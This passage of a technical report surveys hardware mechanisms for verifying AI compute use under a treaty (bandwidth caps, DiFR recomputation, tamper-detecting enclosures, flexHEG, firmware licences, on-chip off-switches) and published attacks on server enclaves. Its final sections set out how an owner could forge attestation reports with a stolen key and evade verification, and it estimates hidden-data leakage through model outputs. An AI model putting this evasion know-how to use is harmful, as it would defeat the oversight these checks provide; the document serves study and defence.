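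The design also restricts memory. Training needs much more memory than inference because it stores extra values for every parameter. Lucid estimates that training a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the assumed frontier, would take at least 480 TB of fast memory. A pod has 13.5 TB, so the prover would have to spread the model over at least 36 pods and pass intermediate results between them. To prevent that, a router would send every request to a randomly chosen pod. With 100 pods, a message meant for a particular pod would reach it 1% of the time.

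Lucid estimates that these restrictions would make the 60-trillion-parameter run at least 350 times as expensive. The figure comes from Lucid's AI-generated analysis, which uses assumptions that favour a cheater. With a bandwidth cap of 10 Gbit/s, the estimate would fall to 35 times. Nobody has built or attacked the system yet, though Lucid is working on a version for its testbed.

At Lucid's 8 bytes per parameter, a smaller model, of up to about 1.7 trillion parameters, could fit inside one pod and train there without exceeding the bandwidth cap, although training on a single rack would be slow. Lucid claims only to deter training of models larger than today's frontier.

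Bandwidth caps would also inconvenience honest operators, because AI agents that browse the web or run code would have to do so from outside the pod and send each result back in as a new request. Lucid also has plans for recomputation, but it considers caps a good first step because the verifier needs no access to model weights or users' data. However, caps can't be used to tell a permitted model from a forbidden one of similar size.

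### Recomputation when the numbers do not quite match

Recomputation can make that distinction, because the verifier reruns a sample of the recorded prompts on the declared model. But an honest rerun often gives a different answer.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and the order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the type of GPU, its software and how many other requests it is handling. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness turned off, and produced 80 different answers.

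Software that fixes the order of additions can remove rounding differences when both sides use identical chips and programs. Cryptographic proofs can also show that a computation was correct, but one system needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. DiFR measures how far an answer differs from the verifier's own calculation and allows differences that look like rounding.

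The main version, Token-DiFR, depends on how language models choose words. The model gives every possible next token *i* a score *ℓᵢ*. The software adds random noise *gᵢ*, multiplied by a setting called temperature, *T*, and picks the token with the highest total:

*zᵢ* = *ℓᵢ* + *T* × *gᵢ*.

The noise comes from a seed. If prover and verifier use the same seed, they add the same noise, so only rounding should make their choices differ. The check then goes as follows:

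1. The verifier feeds the prompt and the recorded answer into its own copy of the model. It can process the whole answer at once, typically three to five times as fast as generating it.
2. At each position it computes the totals and finds the token it would have chosen.
3. It subtracts the total of the prover's token from the total of its own. If the tokens are the same, the difference is zero.
4. It averages the differences over many tokens and flags the batch if the average exceeds a threshold, which it has set using honest runs.

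If the verifier's best token scores 12.31 and the prover's token scores 12.30, rounding easily explains the difference. If the prover's token scores 9.0, something else is probably wrong, such as a different model or seed. One odd token is weak evidence, so the verifier decides based on the average across tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between prover and verifier. They also tested whether the method could detect quantisation, the storing of a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory and computing time. For 4-bit quantisation, 300 tokens were enough for an AUC above 0.999. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest batch scores worse than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

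They also measured detection with the false-alarm rate held to 1%. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the method reliably detected four deviations within a few thousand tokens: 4-bit quantisation, lower precision in the model's working memory, a wrong seed, and a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, it performed worse when the honest runs came from both A100 and H200 GPUs. The two chips round differently, so the verifier had to tolerate more variation, and the small temperature change became hard to detect. When both sides used H200s, the results were about as good as for Llama.

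A 1% false-alarm rate is good for a bench test but would need careful handling in a treaty, because a verifier that checked 10,000 honest batches a day would get 100 false alarms. Rechecking those batches with more tokens would clear most of them if the errors were random, but a systematic difference between two chips would show up again. The amount of computing needed is a smaller worry. Rechecking 1% of a cluster's output would take about 0.2% to 0.3% as much computing as producing all of it, because checking is faster than generating.

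The shared seed also limits how much a prover can hide in a model's answers. Where the tokens differ, there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives. If 2% of tokens left a free choice among three, 1,000 tokens could carry about 32 hidden bits. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, at the output Cankaya assumed for H100s, could then leak about 9.5 Mbit/s, which is far too much to ignore. This figure is crude, but it falls between Cankaya's two estimates for such hidden traffic.

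A second version, Activation-DiFR, has the prover send compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values and can detect 4-bit quantisation from just two tokens. But it checks only that the model would produce those values when reading that text. A prover could write any text, run it through the right model and send perfect fingerprints. Token-DiFR is better for catching a prover that tries to smuggle out data, while Activation-DiFR is useful for quick checks of which model is running.

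DiFR also has commercial uses. Some companies that host the open model Kimi K2 have reached only 61% to 72% similarity with a reference version, on a rough measure of how the model calls tools. The code for Token-DiFR is public and works with vLLM, a common program for running language models. Tests so far have covered misconfigured models and simulated bugs, but not a prover that knows the threshold and tries to stay just below it.

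### Amodo's pilot on H200s

Amodo plans to use DiFR for the recomputation in its pilot on a rack of H200s, checking samples of the traffic that the taps record. The pilot covers only inference, so it would not check whether a declared training run followed the agreed code and data.

Using one type of GPU avoids the mixed-chip problem that Karvonen and colleagues ran into, if the checking machines also have H200s, but matching hashed packets to particular answers is still difficult. Published results from the rack would be the first evidence of how often taps and recomputation fail when used together.

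Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, wrote in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that the pilot was still under construction in Sheffield in August 2026. The essay openly promotes his company's field. Milton estimates that only about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on this kind of verification, which may help explain the slow progress. No results from the pilot are confirmed.

Milton invited the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to review the design. Whether the Institute has accepted is unconfirmed. More ambitiously, the Institute could attack the AI parts of the system by trying to disguise training as inference. That would test the assumption behind both the caps and the recomputation, but it would not cover physical attacks on the taps or servers.

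## Tamper-detecting enclosures, firmware locks and redesigned chips

An owner who can open a server can probe its wiring, extract its keys or add a hidden drive. A tamper-detecting enclosure, a casing with sensors, should reveal or stop such attempts. Firmware locks and redesigned chips guard against an owner who stops cooperating, because the chip will not run without permission. Builders have published much less test data on any of these than on network taps or memory wipes.

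### How an enclosure detects an intrusion

A typical enclosure works as follows:

1. The casing contains a sensing layer, such as a winding track of conductor that covers every side.
2. A monitor inside the casing continuously measures the layer's resistance or capacitance. A drill that cuts or bends the track changes the reading.
3. The monitor's firmware compares each reading with an expected range. A narrow range catches finer tools, but it also causes more false alarms as the casing warms up and cools down.
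4. If a reading falls outside the range, the monitor triggers a response.

The monitor has to sit behind the layer it protects, because an attacker who reached it first could make it report normal readings. It also needs a battery, because otherwise the owner could unplug the server and open it without detection.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses several other sensors. One detects foreign objects by measuring how they change the pattern of radio waves inside the enclosure, but researchers had tested that prototype only with metal probes. Others detect lasers, radiation, sudden voltage changes or unusual temperatures. If several monitors can each trigger the response, an attacker can't prevent it by disabling just one.

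The right response to tampering depends on what the verifier wants to prevent. Recording the event may be enough if inspectors can visit, as CNAS argued. Erasing the chip's keys stops it from signing attestation reports or decrypting stored data, but the owner could still use it for work that needs no attestation. To enforce a rule on future use, the enclosure has to disable the chip permanently, for example by blowing microscopic fuses on it. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes tests of physically destroying a GPU after tampering.

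An enclosure can use a physically unclonable function (PUF) to protect a key without a battery. The PUF derives the key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure's wall, so damage to the wall destroys the key. But deriving the key may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds. An attacker may also be able to read the key as it passes through the chip's circuits.

False alarms do more harm when an enclosure responds more strongly to tampering. A false alarm leads only to an inspection if the enclosure just records the event, but costs tens of thousands of dollars if the enclosure disables the chip. At one false alarm per thousand enclosures a year, an owner of 100,000 separately enclosed GPUs would lose about 100 annually.

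### TamperSec's enclosure

TamperSec's design follows the same basic plan. In 2025, the company advertised for an electronic engineer to design sensor layers, networks of conductive traces and shielding, and for an embedded-systems engineer to write the monitoring firmware. The work included tests under heat and electromagnetic interference, both likely causes of false alarms in a data centre.

TamperSec was a small, early-stage company. Applicants were to have interviews and a trial working period with its founder, Jonathan Happel. TamperSec's *Business Development Lead*, a listing with an application deadline of 16 March 2025, describes a role finding early adopters and developing pilot programmes. An undated listing, TamperSec's *Cofounder*, offers an equal share of the founders' equity to someone who would deal with customers, investors and governments. It mentions interest from government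 bodies and philanthropic funders but no sales.

The enclosure has no confirmed public demonstration, bench measurement or independent attack test, so on the public evidence it has not reached the demonstration stage. TamperSec may have a private prototype, since makers of secure hardware often keep their sensor designs secret. The company's current size is also unconfirmed. Happel's later work on GPU fingerprinting uses a separate method that identifies a chip but does not detect whether anyone has opened its casing.

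TamperSec's claim to prevent nanometre-scale modifications is more plausible than it may sound. An attacker would first have to get a large, specialised machine to the chip, or the chip to the machine, and the enclosure only has to detect that, not the modification itself. The company could support its claim by publishing the smallest hole its sensors detect, how quickly they respond and how often they raise false alarms at normal operating temperatures.

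### Certified servers

Companies already sell tamper-responsive hardware to protect cryptographic keys. FIPS 140 is a US government standard for such equipment, and Level 4 is its highest rating. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes the ENFORCER SRX1, made by the company Private Machines, as the first cloud-ready server certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 4. The server detects and responds to physical and software tampering, and can run Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing passwords and keys.

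The ENFORCER is therefore much more mature than TamperSec's enclosure, as it is a finished product certified against a known standard. But certification is weaker evidence of security than a pilot that has been attacked, because a state could spend years practising on spare units. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four Level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these devices, although researchers had broken an older IBM one. They still thought states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and said the cost per device was hard to estimate.

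The makers also publish little about how their defences work. Secrecy can slow a thief, but it makes the product less useful between rival governments. A verifier that cannot examine the sensors has to trust the manufacturer's claims about them, and a prover may suspect that the sealed box contains a listening device.

### Cooling, cables and repairs

AI servers are much harder to enclose than servers that store keys. An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so 72 of them produce up to about 86 kilowatts of heat, all of which must pass through the enclosure.

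The sensing layer can go between the chip and its cooling plate, but it must be very thin and conduct heat well. Alternatively, the enclosure can surround both the chip and the cooling equipment. Air cooling then needs openings, which an attacker could use. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool, and using radio sensors to detect changes in the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

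Cables also have to cross the enclosure's boundary, and an attacker can read or change any unencrypted data outside it. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting an H100's NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of 3% of the chip's computing power, compared with 0.5% for its slower PCIe connection. An enclosure around a whole rack would keep the NVLink cables inside and avoid the 3% overhead.

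But bigger enclosures make repairs harder. If each GPU had a 5% chance of needing repair in a year, a rack of 72 would have about a 2.5% chance (0.95⁷²) of getting through the year without a repair. Technicians would have to open nearly every rack, and each repair would give the owner an opportunity to tamper. To avoid this, the operator could include spare GPUs and leave failed ones in place. This is easier in NVIDIA's racks, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's grids of AI chips, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. A rack-sized enclosure would also let an attacker reach every GPU in the rack with a single break-in.

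Petrie and Aarne treat a cost increase of 1% to 2% as roughly the most that developers would ordinarily accept, or 5% if regulations required it. No published measurements show whether an enclosure for a modern AI rack could meet either limit. Seals and cameras would be cheaper, and nuclear inspectors already use them. Some Cold War seals reportedly turned out to be breakable, but secretly breaking the seals on thousands of servers watched by cameras would be much harder than breaking one.

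### How flexHEG would enforce a rule

FlexHEG adds active control to the enclosure. Its guarantee processor is a small computer with an open design, which outsiders can audit more easily than an AI chip. Petrie and Aarne favour connecting it to an interlock, a component that data and instructions pass through on their way into the AI chip. Unlike a power sensor, which can only observe the chip, the interlock can block this flow.

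In outline, it would handle a job that uses many accelerators like this:

1. The operator declares which accelerators will exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor checks the list, either with an outside authority or against a local table of keys. It then shares encryption keys only with the approved machines, so any other accelerator that receives the data cannot read them.
3. The operator's software declares each operation as the accelerator performs it. The guarantee processor repeats a random part of the calculation to check the declaration.
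4. The processor compares the record of operations with the rules.
5. If the job complies, the processor can sign a certificate to that effect without revealing the model. If the job breaks an enforced rule, the processor stops passing on data.

The accelerators have to share their records to enforce, for example, a limit on the total computation used to train a model. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each kept only a single running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, counting its own work twice and reporting 5,000 instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne propose listing each accelerator's count separately and keeping the highest count seen for each. For a million accelerators, the list would take about 30 megabytes, small compared with the data they normally exchange.

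A developer could also stop just below the limit, save the model and load it into a supposedly new job. To prevent this, the interlock could refuse large amounts of outside data unless an auditor had checked the data or recorded its hash three months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per job, a developer would then need ten jobs and nine three-month waits to reach 10²⁷, which would take more than two years.

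Checking every operation is harder. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a record of the operations might grow by 10 kilobytes a second per accelerator, or 1 gigabyte a second for 100,000 accelerators. No single guarantee processor could store the whole record, so the processors would have to divide the analysis. Nobody has yet published a demonstration of this on a large AI workload.

### Firmware, retrofit and integrated versions

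A version with more protection generally takes longer to deploy. The times in this table are Petrie and Aarne's estimates.

| Version | Time needed | Resistance to an owner's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware update to existing chips | 2 to 4 years, if integration is easy | Secure boot blocks unsigned firmware, but a physical attack may get past it |
| Device added to existing servers | 2 to 4 years, if integration is easy | Depends heavily on the enclosure; the owner may disconnect the device or send it false data |
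| Circuits built into new accelerators | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development | Strongest, because signals stay inside the chip |

The last estimate allows 1 to 4 years to change the leading chip designs, counted from when a manufacturer begins serious work on the change, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older chips to become too outdated for frontier work.

A small team cannot get its own firmware past secure boot without the manufacturer's signature, a commercial obstacle that the estimates do not include. Built-in circuits also need the manufacturer's cooperation and are hard for outsiders to inspect.

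That leaves added devices as the best route for an independent team. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the wider cluster. Amazon already plans to use its own controllers in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, so replacing them is feasible, at least for a large customer. But traffic that stays on NVLink does not pass through the controller. The controller might compensate by reading the accelerator's memory directly, but NVIDIA's implementation of confidential computing blocked such access when Petrie and Aarne wrote, and an attacker might be able to falsify what it read.

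### What became of the 2025 target

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, projected that a consolidated research effort would demonstrate "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. The goal was for every part to reach technology-readiness level 7 or above, which normally means a prototype has been shown working in its intended setting. There was also to be no practical way to bypass the checks without permanently breaking the device.

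In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report from the same month, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) described an effort already under way to build a simpler prototype, an open-source proof of concept using ready-made parts and costing less than $5,000 per unit. They said it would not meet all of the security requirements and was meant as a starting point for other researchers.

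In a February 2025 talk, *flexHEG*, Dalrymple divided the design into six component problems and said they were "still not all completely solved". Petrie and Aarne reported that by April a prototype could take high-resolution power measurements. A power sensor alone cannot enforce a limit, and they still listed the enclosure, the guarantee processor and the automated checks as future projects.

It is unconfirmed whether anyone had built a complete device combining these parts by the end of 2025, or has since. Ammann and Dalrymple later proposed a $30 million programme that aimed for readiness level 5 or 6, below the memo's target for 2025. That target apparently slipped by years, although it depended on a consolidated effort that the memo did not offer to fund.

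The field is also short of engineers. Petrie and Aarne's estimates for the four main flexHEG projects total at least 42 person-years, not counting the work of combining the results. If Milton is right that about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on AI verification, the four projects would occupy all of them for nearly three years. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks unachievable.

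The open-hardware team in the Protocol Labs directory has also shown prototypes. It is unconfirmed which chips they used, whether any of them could both check its own use and disable itself, and whether anyone tried to defeat them. The power-measuring device could be one of them, but no public record links it to them. Without public code or a detailed account, there is too little evidence to place these prototypes even at the demonstration stage.

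### Licences enforced by firmware

A firmware licence is a simpler way to control a chip, because the firmware only has to decide whether the chip may run. Mithril's off-switch controlled one borrowed model, while this lock would stop the whole chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) sets out a version for export controls. With a one-time number added, as in attestation, the process could work as follows:

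1. The chip generates a one-time number, and the owner sends it to the regulator.
2. The regulator signs a licence that contains this number and a compute allowance, which is the amount of work the chip may do.
3. After secure boot, the chip's firmware checks the signature and the number, so an old licence will not work again.
4. The chip runs and deducts its work from the allowance.
5. When the allowance runs out, the licence expires and the chip refuses to compute until it receives a new one.

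The owner can deliver the messages by any route, so the chip does not need an internet connection. The 2024 design would also let a chip store several licences, so a late delivery would not interrupt its work. The allowance could be measured in operations or, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests, in memory transfers.

Unlike a time limit, an allowance of work lasts longer if the chip runs slowly or sits idle. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so an allowance of about 5.1 × 10²¹ operations would last 30 days at full speed and 60 days at half speed. An owner who planned to break an agreement could leave chips idle, save up their allowances and use them after the regulator had stopped issuing licences. A time limit would prevent this, but it requires a clock that the owner cannot stop or turn back.

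The lock cannot distinguish permitted models from forbidden ones. However, a regulator could refuse to renew a licence until auditors received evidence of how the owner used the chips. Under ordinary attestation, missing evidence has no such direct consequence.

The 2024 design was meant for deployment within a year, ideally through an update to chips already sold. An owner who intends to cheat can keep the old firmware unless the chip already has a mechanism that forces updates, so the lock is more useful on chips that have not yet shipped. No deployment on an AI chip is confirmed.

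### Thousands of locks on one chip

With a firmware lock, an attacker may need to defeat only one check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a September 2025 paper by Petrie, proposes removing this weakness by building thousands of security blocks into the chip. Each block would check its own licences and control an essential function nearby, such as addition or data routing. Without a valid licence, a block would stop its part of the chip, and the chip's results would be wrong.

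Each block would hold a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on. A valid licence raises the allowance, and each operation lowers it by one. The manufacturer would build the regulator's public key permanently into the circuit. A block needs only this key to check licences, so the main design has no secret for an attacker to extract.

Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, based mainly on a published signature-checking circuit of about 9,000 logic gates. Ten thousand blocks would then need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

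The large number of blocks would make physical attacks much harder. If an attacker can alter a block without damaging the circuit around it 99.9% of the time, the chance of altering all 10,000 blocks without an error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The attacker might not need to alter all of them, but an attempt to alter even 5,000 would succeed less than 1% of the time.

This calculation assumes that an attacker has to defeat each block separately. A design flaw common to all the blocks could let the attacker defeat them together, and a stolen signing key would let the attacker issue valid licences without touching the chip. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on one chip. In one design, which uses no cryptography, the block and the regulator share 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence has to reveal 50 that the block picks at random. After about 100 licences over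 five years, half of the secret could be public, and an attacker would have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits. With a one-second delay per attempt, trying every combination would take about a year.

The one-time numbers should cause no trouble. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, using two licences per block per day, would go through about 3.7 trillion licences in five years. The chance that a new 128-bit number matches any of the old ones is around 1 in 10²⁶. (The paper's figures are ten times higher because of an arithmetic slip, which makes no practical difference.)

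Issuing the licences could be harder. A data centre with 100,000 chips and 10,000 blocks per chip would need a billion licences for each renewal, or about 11,600 a second if it renewed them daily. A power cut would also reset every allowance to zero. With randomly generated numbers, the owner could not keep spare licences ready, so the data centre would stay down until the regulator had issued a new licence for every block.

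There is no confirmed chip or simulation of the complete design. The size estimate comes from adding up the sizes of existing circuits, which is a reasonable first check but does not show that thousands of blocks would work inside a modern accelerator without slowing it down. The main design goal is to stop a well-funded private group from secretly unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Petrie treats resisting open attacks by a state as a more ambitious goal.

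### The dispute over remote disablement

NVIDIA's warning that hackers could use a kill switch applies to all these locks. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that anyone who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips that depend on them. A network failure could also stop chips from renewing their licences. Petrie proposes encrypted backups in several places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and licences that last for days. In an emergency, the owner could exchange messages with the regulator by satellite or on a physical storage device. These precautions would make accidents less likely, but each extra copy of a key could be stolen.

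The other worry is that a government would use the lock for surveillance or coercion. Dalrymple would let the government control only which computations may run, and would require it to disclose its policies instead of keeping a secret way to shut a system down. The owner should be able to trust that the mechanism will never secretly read or alter data, even after a firmware update. Policies and licences could arrive over a one-way link, so the mechanism would have no way to send the owner's data out.

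Petrie and colleagues also want all the designs and code to be open, so that owners can build the firmware from source and check what they install. This is a good approach for a purpose-built guarantee processor, but it does not help much with a lock in NVIDIA's closed firmware. Even with an open design, somebody has to take apart a random sample of chips to check that the manufacturer followed it.

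The designers would prevent any one government from changing the rules by requiring signatures from *k* out of *n* parties. This protects owners against a single hostile government but not against a coalition. With five governments and a threshold of three, any three could impose restrictions on the other two. A threshold of five would prevent that, but if licences needed the same five signatures, any one government could stop everybody's chips by refusing to sign. Because *k* parties can approve a change and *n* − *k* + 1 can block one, making changes harder to approve makes them easier to block. Petrie and Aarne propose different thresholds for different kinds of update. Giving licences their own threshold would also help, but a low one would make it easier for a few governments to keep a friendly rule-breaker's chips running.

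The frequency of updates involves a similar choice. Dalrymple suggests that policies might change as often as every ten minutes to allow a quick response to an AI emergency, but a mistaken or malicious policy could then spread just as quickly. The interim report's example is an update every three months, which gives owners more time to object but is far too slow for an emergency.

The designers' best protection against abuse is probably a permanent fallback, a minimal set of rules that owners could always return to and no government could later tighten, such as a limit on how many chips may work together. Refusing to sign an update would then restrict the chips without stopping them. But Petrie and Aarne point out that nobody could fix a security flaw in the fallback without the owners' cooperation, and an owner who wanted to cheat would have good reason to refuse.

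## Published attacks on the hardware these prototypes rely on

Without a protective enclosure, the wiring around a processor is easy for its owner to reach. In 2025 and 2026, academic researchers used that wiring to defeat the enclaves in current Intel and AMD servers, with equipment that cost no more than about $1,000. Others forged attestation reports on AMD servers mainly through software. Manufacturers can patch most of the software flaws, but the physical attacks exploit how server processors encrypt memory, which an update can't change.

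### The 2025 attacks on server memory

The physical attacks all use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Earlier work had estimated that such a set-up cost about $170,000, so only well-funded attackers seemed to pose a threat.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, uses an interposer that only observes memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that it cost under $1,000 and gave the researchers the key that signs SGX attestation reports. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also interferes with memory, and it affects both Intel SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. KU Leuven put the cost at under 50 euros and said the team extracted sensitive data from protected servers. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, says both attacks defeat attestation as well as confidentiality.

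Both attacks work only with DDR4, an older generation of server memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) identifies the affected Intel platform as third-generation Xeon, the platform Mithril Security used to demonstrate AIGovTool.

In October 2025 the WireTap group disclosed TEE.fail, which extended the attacks to newer DDR5 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports results on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 servers, again for under $1,000. Intel lists its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected too. The attacker needs control of the operating system and physical access, for about three minutes according to a news account quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025).

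On the Intel servers, the researchers extracted the key used to authenticate all of a machine's SGX and TDX reports, even though Intel's own checks rated the machine as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign any report on any computer. On the AMD server, they extracted signing keys from a program running in a confidential virtual machine. This is serious for the program's owner, but it does not give an attacker AMD's attestation key.

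The attack also compromised NVIDIA's confidential computing without opening a GPU. Chuang and colleagues presented a GPU attestation report from a different computer as their own, then ran AI software with no enclave protection while passing NVIDIA's checks. They did this with dstack, Phala's software for running programs in enclaves. Gu and colleagues had warned that the confidential virtual machine on the CPU configures the GPU, so anyone who compromises that virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

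### Newer attacks on Intel and AMD

In September 2026 a group from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed *DDRop*, an attack that exploits the lack of a guarantee called freshness (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). The processor can tell that its memory is encrypted but not whether the contents are current, so it accepts old data as new. The attacker has to control the server's software and visit the machine once, briefly, to install a device whose parts cost $159.

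DDRop can defeat attestation without a stolen key. On Intel TDX, the researchers changed the recorded measurement of a virtual machine they controlled, and the genuine processor then signed a false report. This worked even in TDX's stronger optional mode. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls it the first active interposer attack on DDR5.

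Researchers have also forged AMD attestation reports without an interposer. ETH Zurich researchers did this on Zen 5 processors with Fabricked, an attack they disclosed in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. In May, Shen and Qin extracted the secret from which AMD's Milan processors derive their attestation keys (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026). Mior, another ETH Zurich attack, followed in November and gained access to a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News (*New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026). Skyfall, disclosed the same week, only reads data.

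| Attack | Hardware | Access | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Third-generation Intel Xeon | Physical | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical | About $50 | Protected data; attestation defeated |
| TEE.fail | Intel Xeon with DDR5; AMD Zen 5 | Physical, plus the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel certification key, forged SGX and TDX reports; on AMD, a program's signing keys |
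| Fabricked | AMD Zen 5 | Host software | None | Protected memory, forged reports |
| Shen and Qin's attack | AMD Milan | Host software and firmware | None | Root secret, forged reports for any firmware version |
| DDRop | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | One brief visit, plus host software | $159 | On TDX, protected memory and forged reports |
| Mior | AMD Zen 5 | Host software and firmware | A graphics card or similar | Protected memory, forged reports |
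| Skyfall | AMD EPYC | Host software | None | Processor contents, including a disk-encryption key |

### What an update can fix

AMD has issued a firmware fix for Fabricked. It lists firmware fixes for Mior and processor updates for Skyfall, both dated August 2026, and the remaining fixes are due to reach server makers in November and December. A verifier can require the new versions because an attestation report includes which firmware a machine is running.

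Each flaw is fixed only some time after it is found. ETH Zurich reported the Fabricked attack to AMD in August 2025, and AMD published its guidance eight months later. A state that found such a flaw would have no reason to report it.

TEE.fail exploits the fact that the processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same text, which lets an observer recognise repeated values. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change this on existing processors with a microcode update, the usual way of correcting a chip after sale, so no update is coming. DDRop also exploits the designers' omission of a guarantee, so a proper fix requires new hardware.

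The Milan attack uses only software, but an ordinary firmware update probably cannot fix the flaws in chips already sold, because they lie in boot code that cannot be changed after manufacture and in the circuits that protect the chip's fuses. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, so a verifier could refuse reports from Milan chips.

### GPU memory and firmware

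Attacks that flip bits in GPU memory so far provide little evidence about whether the chips in AI data centres are vulnerable. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports eight flipped bits on an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card and none on an A100, a server chip with a different type of memory. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes a stronger attack that gets past error correction, but the researchers tested it only on four workstation cards. Neither attack produced a false attestation report.

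A less publicised attack is more relevant to firmware locks. NVIDIA's CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency-mining card, uses the same silicon as the A100, but its firmware restricts its speed and memory. In *FACEB13D exploit*, Krohn (2026) reports removing those restrictions, which raised the usable memory from 8 or 10 GB to 64 GB. An owner trying to escape a firmware licence would be attempting much the same thing. The silicon is two generations older than Blackwell, so current chips may not have the same weakness.

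### Why vendors exclude physical attacks

Intel said that TEE.fail did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because it also considers these attacks out of scope. NVIDIA excludes attacks that open the chip package. AMD's *TDXRay* also places a set of software techniques for observing memory access patterns outside SEV-SNP's protection.

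This tradeoff is reasonable for most cloud customers because a provider would lose far more than it would gain by attacking its own machines.

An earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, encrypted memory in a way that resisted these attacks, but it covered only 512 MB. The server version lacks that resistance but covers up to 1 TB, about 2,000 times as much, and a large AI model needs that extra space to run. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel discontinued the older version partly because of its performance, and describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic.

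De Meulemeester and colleagues are more critical, because companies sell confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider itself. They point out that a dishonest technician, a tampered shipment or a government order could provide the access DDRop needs. The criticism of the marketing is fair, though a customer can reduce the risk by choosing its provider carefully.

Under a treaty, the verifier can't choose, and the prover starts with every kind of access in the table. Cost is no obstacle, because a TEE.fail set-up costs less than 0.3% as much as one of the servers it would attack. Cankaya's figure of $12 million for 256 GPUs implies about $375,000 for an eight-GPU server. The vendors' promise excludes the very attacker the verifier is worried about.

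### What an owner can do with a stolen key

Suppose a state has agreed to run only an approved model in a certain data centre. It takes one server out of service, extracts the key that certifies the server's TDX reports, and copies the key to an ordinary computer. The next check could go like this:

1. The verifier sends a fresh challenge.
2. The ordinary computer writes a report containing the challenge and the expected hashes of the approved software. It has not loaded any of that software.
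3. It signs the report. The certificates lead back to Intel, and Intel's records show a genuine, up-to-date processor.
4. For the GPU's part, the computer passes the challenge to a genuine NVIDIA GPU elsewhere in the building and returns the answer.
5. The verifier accepts both reports, while the real servers run the forbidden model.

The same key can sign a false usage log, so a list of permitted jobs would look authentic even if none of them ran. If a location check accepts a signature from the CPU's enclave, the key can also support a false location claim, just as a copied GPU key would. A check that requires the GPU's own key is safer, because none of these attacks extracted that key and relaying each challenge to a GPU abroad would take too long.

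Each Intel key belongs to a particular machine, which limits the attack. A verifier with a complete inventory would notice if 1,000 servers all reported as the same one, so the owner would need a key from each server. If a technician could process one server a day, ten technicians would finish 1,000 in 100 days, which a state could manage. Intel could revoke the keys only after somebody discovered the theft.

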